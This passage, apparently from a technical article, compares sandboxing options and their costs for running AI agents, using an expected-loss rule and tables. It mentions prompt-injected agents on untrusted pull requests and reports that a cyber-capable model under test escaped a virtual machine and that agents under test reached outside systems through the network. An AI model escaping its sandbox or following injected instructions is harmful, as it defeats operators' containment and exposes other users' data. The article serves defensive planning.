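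Administrators who run confidential containers must also maintain an attestation service. Red Hat has automated part of the set-up for Intel processors that they used to do by hand on each node. The attestation check itself takes almost no time, about 24 ms when Yang and colleagues measured it on their own system.

Sandboxes also add work for developers. Prasakis informally surveyed 80 people and found that fewer than 40% of those who used coding agents ran them in a sandbox. Setting up the environment and sharing files with it were among the obstacles. The survey covered agents on people's own computers, but a team that finds its Kubernetes sandbox too awkward can also bypass it, and the company would then be paying for unused protection.

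The following table compares some of these costs across the options for a company whose 64 small agents would fill one node as ordinary containers. It assumes the same $1 an hour per node, $1,000 a day for an engineer, and builds that slow down by the lower figures from Moore and Zenla. The numbers of working days are guesses, and a company should replace them with its own.

| Option | Extra machines per year | Extra work per year | Total, rounded |
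|---|---|---|---|
| Separate nodes for the agents | $8,800 for up to one more node | 3 days | $12,000 |
| gVisor | $3,400 for longer jobs | 10 days | $13,000 |
| Kata with 160 MiB overhead | $4,800 for longer jobs and memory | 30 days | $35,000 |
| Confidential containers | $16,000 for longer jobs and memory | 100 days | $116,000 |

With these numbers, memory is a small part of the cost of a microVM. Running 55 agents per node instead of 64 adds only about $1,400 a year. Memory would be a larger share of the cost for a company with thousands of agents, because machine costs grow with the number of agents while the work stays mostly the same.

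### The decision rule

Extra isolation is worth buying if it costs less than the loss it prevents:

```
added cost  <  (chance of a breach without it - chance with it) x damage
```

Both probabilities should cover the same period, such as a year, and count only breaches that the mechanism can affect. A second kernel, for example, affects container escapes but not leaks through the Git host.

Nobody has measured this reduction in the chance of a breach for AI agents. A company can't tell from the published attack tests and Google's bulletins how often an attacker will use a kernel flaw against its agents. But the reduction can't be larger than the chance that somebody would have escaped from the ordinary container.

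The rule is still useful in reverse. Dividing the cost by the damage gives the smallest fall that would justify the expense, in percentage points per year:

| Option | Damage of $100,000 | $1 million | $10 million | $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gVisor, $13,000 | 13 | 1.3 | 0.13 | 0.013 |
| Kata, $35,000 | 35 | 3.5 | 0.35 | 0.035 |
| Confidential containers, $116,000 | Never worth it | 12 | 1.2 | 0.12 |

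If an escape would cost the company $100,000, Kata would have to prevent about one every three years to be worth its cost, which is implausible for most companies. If an escape would cost $100 million, preventing one in roughly 3,000 years would be enough. Between $1 million and $10 million, the decision depends on how likely Kata is to prevent an escape in a given year, which the company can only guess.

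Running agents on separate nodes limits the damage from a container escape without making one less likely. An attacker who escapes finds only other agents on the node and not, for example, the billing program. This makes separate nodes a serious alternative to microVMs.

Suppose an escape from the coding agent's container has a 2% chance of happening in a year, and would cost $5 million on a shared node or $500,000 on a node that runs only agents. Suppose also that gVisor and Kata each stop nine out of ten escapes.

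| Set-up | Expected loss per year | Cost of protection | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary containers, shared nodes | $100,000 | None | $100,000 |
| Ordinary containers, separate nodes | $10,000 | $12,000 | $22,000 |
| gVisor, shared nodes | $10,000 | $13,000 | $23,000 |
| Kata, shared nodes | $10,000 | $35,000 | $45,000 |
| gVisor, separate nodes | $1,000 | $25,000 | $26,000 |
| Kata, separate nodes | $1,000 | $47,000 | $48,000 |

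Any one of the measures is much better than none, and the cheapest is as good as the most expensive. Once the agents have their own nodes, a second kernel has less left to protect. In this example, adding gVisor is worth its cost if the chance of an escape is above 2.9% a year, and adding Kata is worth its cost if the chance is above 7.8%.

The calculation applies only if the attacker stays on the node. If the node holds credentials that work elsewhere in the cluster, an escape could still cost millions, and the company would need a separate cluster or a second kernel.

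### An internal agent with fixed tools

Some agents don't run code that they write. An internal assistant might only search tickets, read a calendar and post a summary, using three functions that the company's developers wrote. A hijacked assistant can misuse those functions, but it would need a flaw in one of them before it could attack the kernel.

An ordinary container at Restricted level with a network policy is enough here. Even if an escape would cost $10 million, a second kernel that lowers the annual chance of one by 0.01 percentage points reduces the expected loss by only $1,000 a year, far less than gVisor costs. The money is better spent on narrower permissions for the three functions.

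If the tools are command-line programs, a process sandbox can isolate them from each other with little overhead. Wang and Zheng's Sandlock uses the Linux kernel's own restrictions and adds about 5 ms to each start. It doesn't try to protect against kernel flaws, which is acceptable for reviewed programs. If the assistant later gains a shell or a code interpreter, its tools are no longer fixed, and the company should treat it like the coding agent.

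### The coding agent on untrusted pull requests

Anyone on the internet can send this agent instructions and code, so the company should expect regular attempted attacks. Few will include a working exploit for an up-to-date kernel, but a newly disclosed flaw may go unpatched for days.

Separate nodes with gVisor are a sensible default. In the example above, they cost slightly more than separate nodes alone, but the 2% figure was a guess, and at 5% gVisor would pay for itself. gVisor also protects the other agents on the node, whose workspaces may contain private code from different teams. Kata is worth the extra cost if the project's tests fail in gVisor or if the agent needs root to install system packages.

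The cheaper choice is to keep ordinary containers on nodes that run nothing else, hold no useful credentials and are deleted after a day. A company whose repositories are all public has little to lose on such a node. It can also have a maintainer review each outsider's pull request before the agent runs it. This takes a few minutes per request and requires no new software, but the maintainer may miss instructions hidden in a long change.

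### Many customers' code on shared nodes

A company that runs agents for many customers has the strongest reason to use microVMs. One escape can expose the data of every customer on the node, and any customer could be the attacker. IBM Cloud's chief technology officer told The Stack that IBM uses Kata for its online shell and build pipelines for this reason. MicroVMs also run at a steadier speed when neighbouring workloads are busy, which matters because customers notice when someone else's build slows down theirs.

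The alternative is a separate node for each customer. If the nodes are rented virtual machines, the cloud provider's hypervisor already separates them, and the provider is responsible for patching it. A node with 4 GiB would cost about $550 a year at the assumed price. Kata on one shared node would cost about $39,000, including the 30 days of work. If the customers' agents run rarely enough that one shared node can serve them all, separate nodes are cheaper for up to about 70 customers.

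Beyond that, idle nodes become expensive and microVMs are the better choice. A company that can't run Kata can use gVisor. Ordinary containers on shared nodes save money, but the first escape would wipe out the savings and could end the business.

### A cyber-capable agent under test

Some companies test whether a model can break out of a sandbox or attack other machines. An attempt is then almost certain, because attacking is the agent's task. Trail of Bits reported that one such model had escaped from an ordinary QEMU virtual machine, so a microVM on a node shared with other workloads isn't enough for these tests.

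The test should run on a separate physical machine with its own network and no credentials for anything else. A bare-metal server at $4 an hour costs about $670 a week, which is small compared with the damage it could prevent. Running the agent in a Firecracker guest on that server adds little to the cost, because the test is temporary and needs no integration with the company's cluster.

A tester might reasonably skip the microVM and run ordinary containers on the separate machine. If the machine holds nothing of value and the tester erases it afterwards, an agent that escapes its container gains very little. The network controls then have to contain the agent by themselves. In the July 2026 incidents, agents under test reached outside systems through the network, so a team with limited money should spend it on the firewall and a person to check it before buying a stronger sandbox.

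### Regulated data on a cloud its owner does not trust

Suppose a hospital wants an agent to analyse patient records on rented servers, and the provider's administrators must not be able to read the records. Of the five mechanisms, only confidential containers are designed for this.

Even so, they are hard to justify by expected loss alone. If the chance that an administrator reads the records is 0.1% a year and the damage would be $50 million, perfect protection would be worth $50,000 a year, less than half the estimated cost. A law or a contract usually decides the matter. If one forbids the hospital to use the cloud without this protection, the hospital should compare the cost with the value of using the cloud at all.

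The hospital could avoid the problem by running the agent on its own servers or with a provider it trusts. An agent with 16 GiB needs only a modest machine, and the hospital may already have staff to run its servers. The hospital could also remove names and other identifying details before the data leaves, if the analysis still works without them.

Where confidential computing is unavoidable, several pods can share one confidential virtual machine, as Yang and colleagues propose. Their system needs about 793 MB for the machine and 2 MB for each additional idle pod, so a 64 GB server could hold roughly 60 agents with 1 GB each, twice as many as if each agent had its own virtual machine. However, the pods share a kernel, and a hijacked agent that exploits it could read the other agents' records. This may be acceptable for agents that work on the same hospital's data with reviewed tools. Agents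 that run generated code or belong to different hospitals should each have their own confidential virtual machine.
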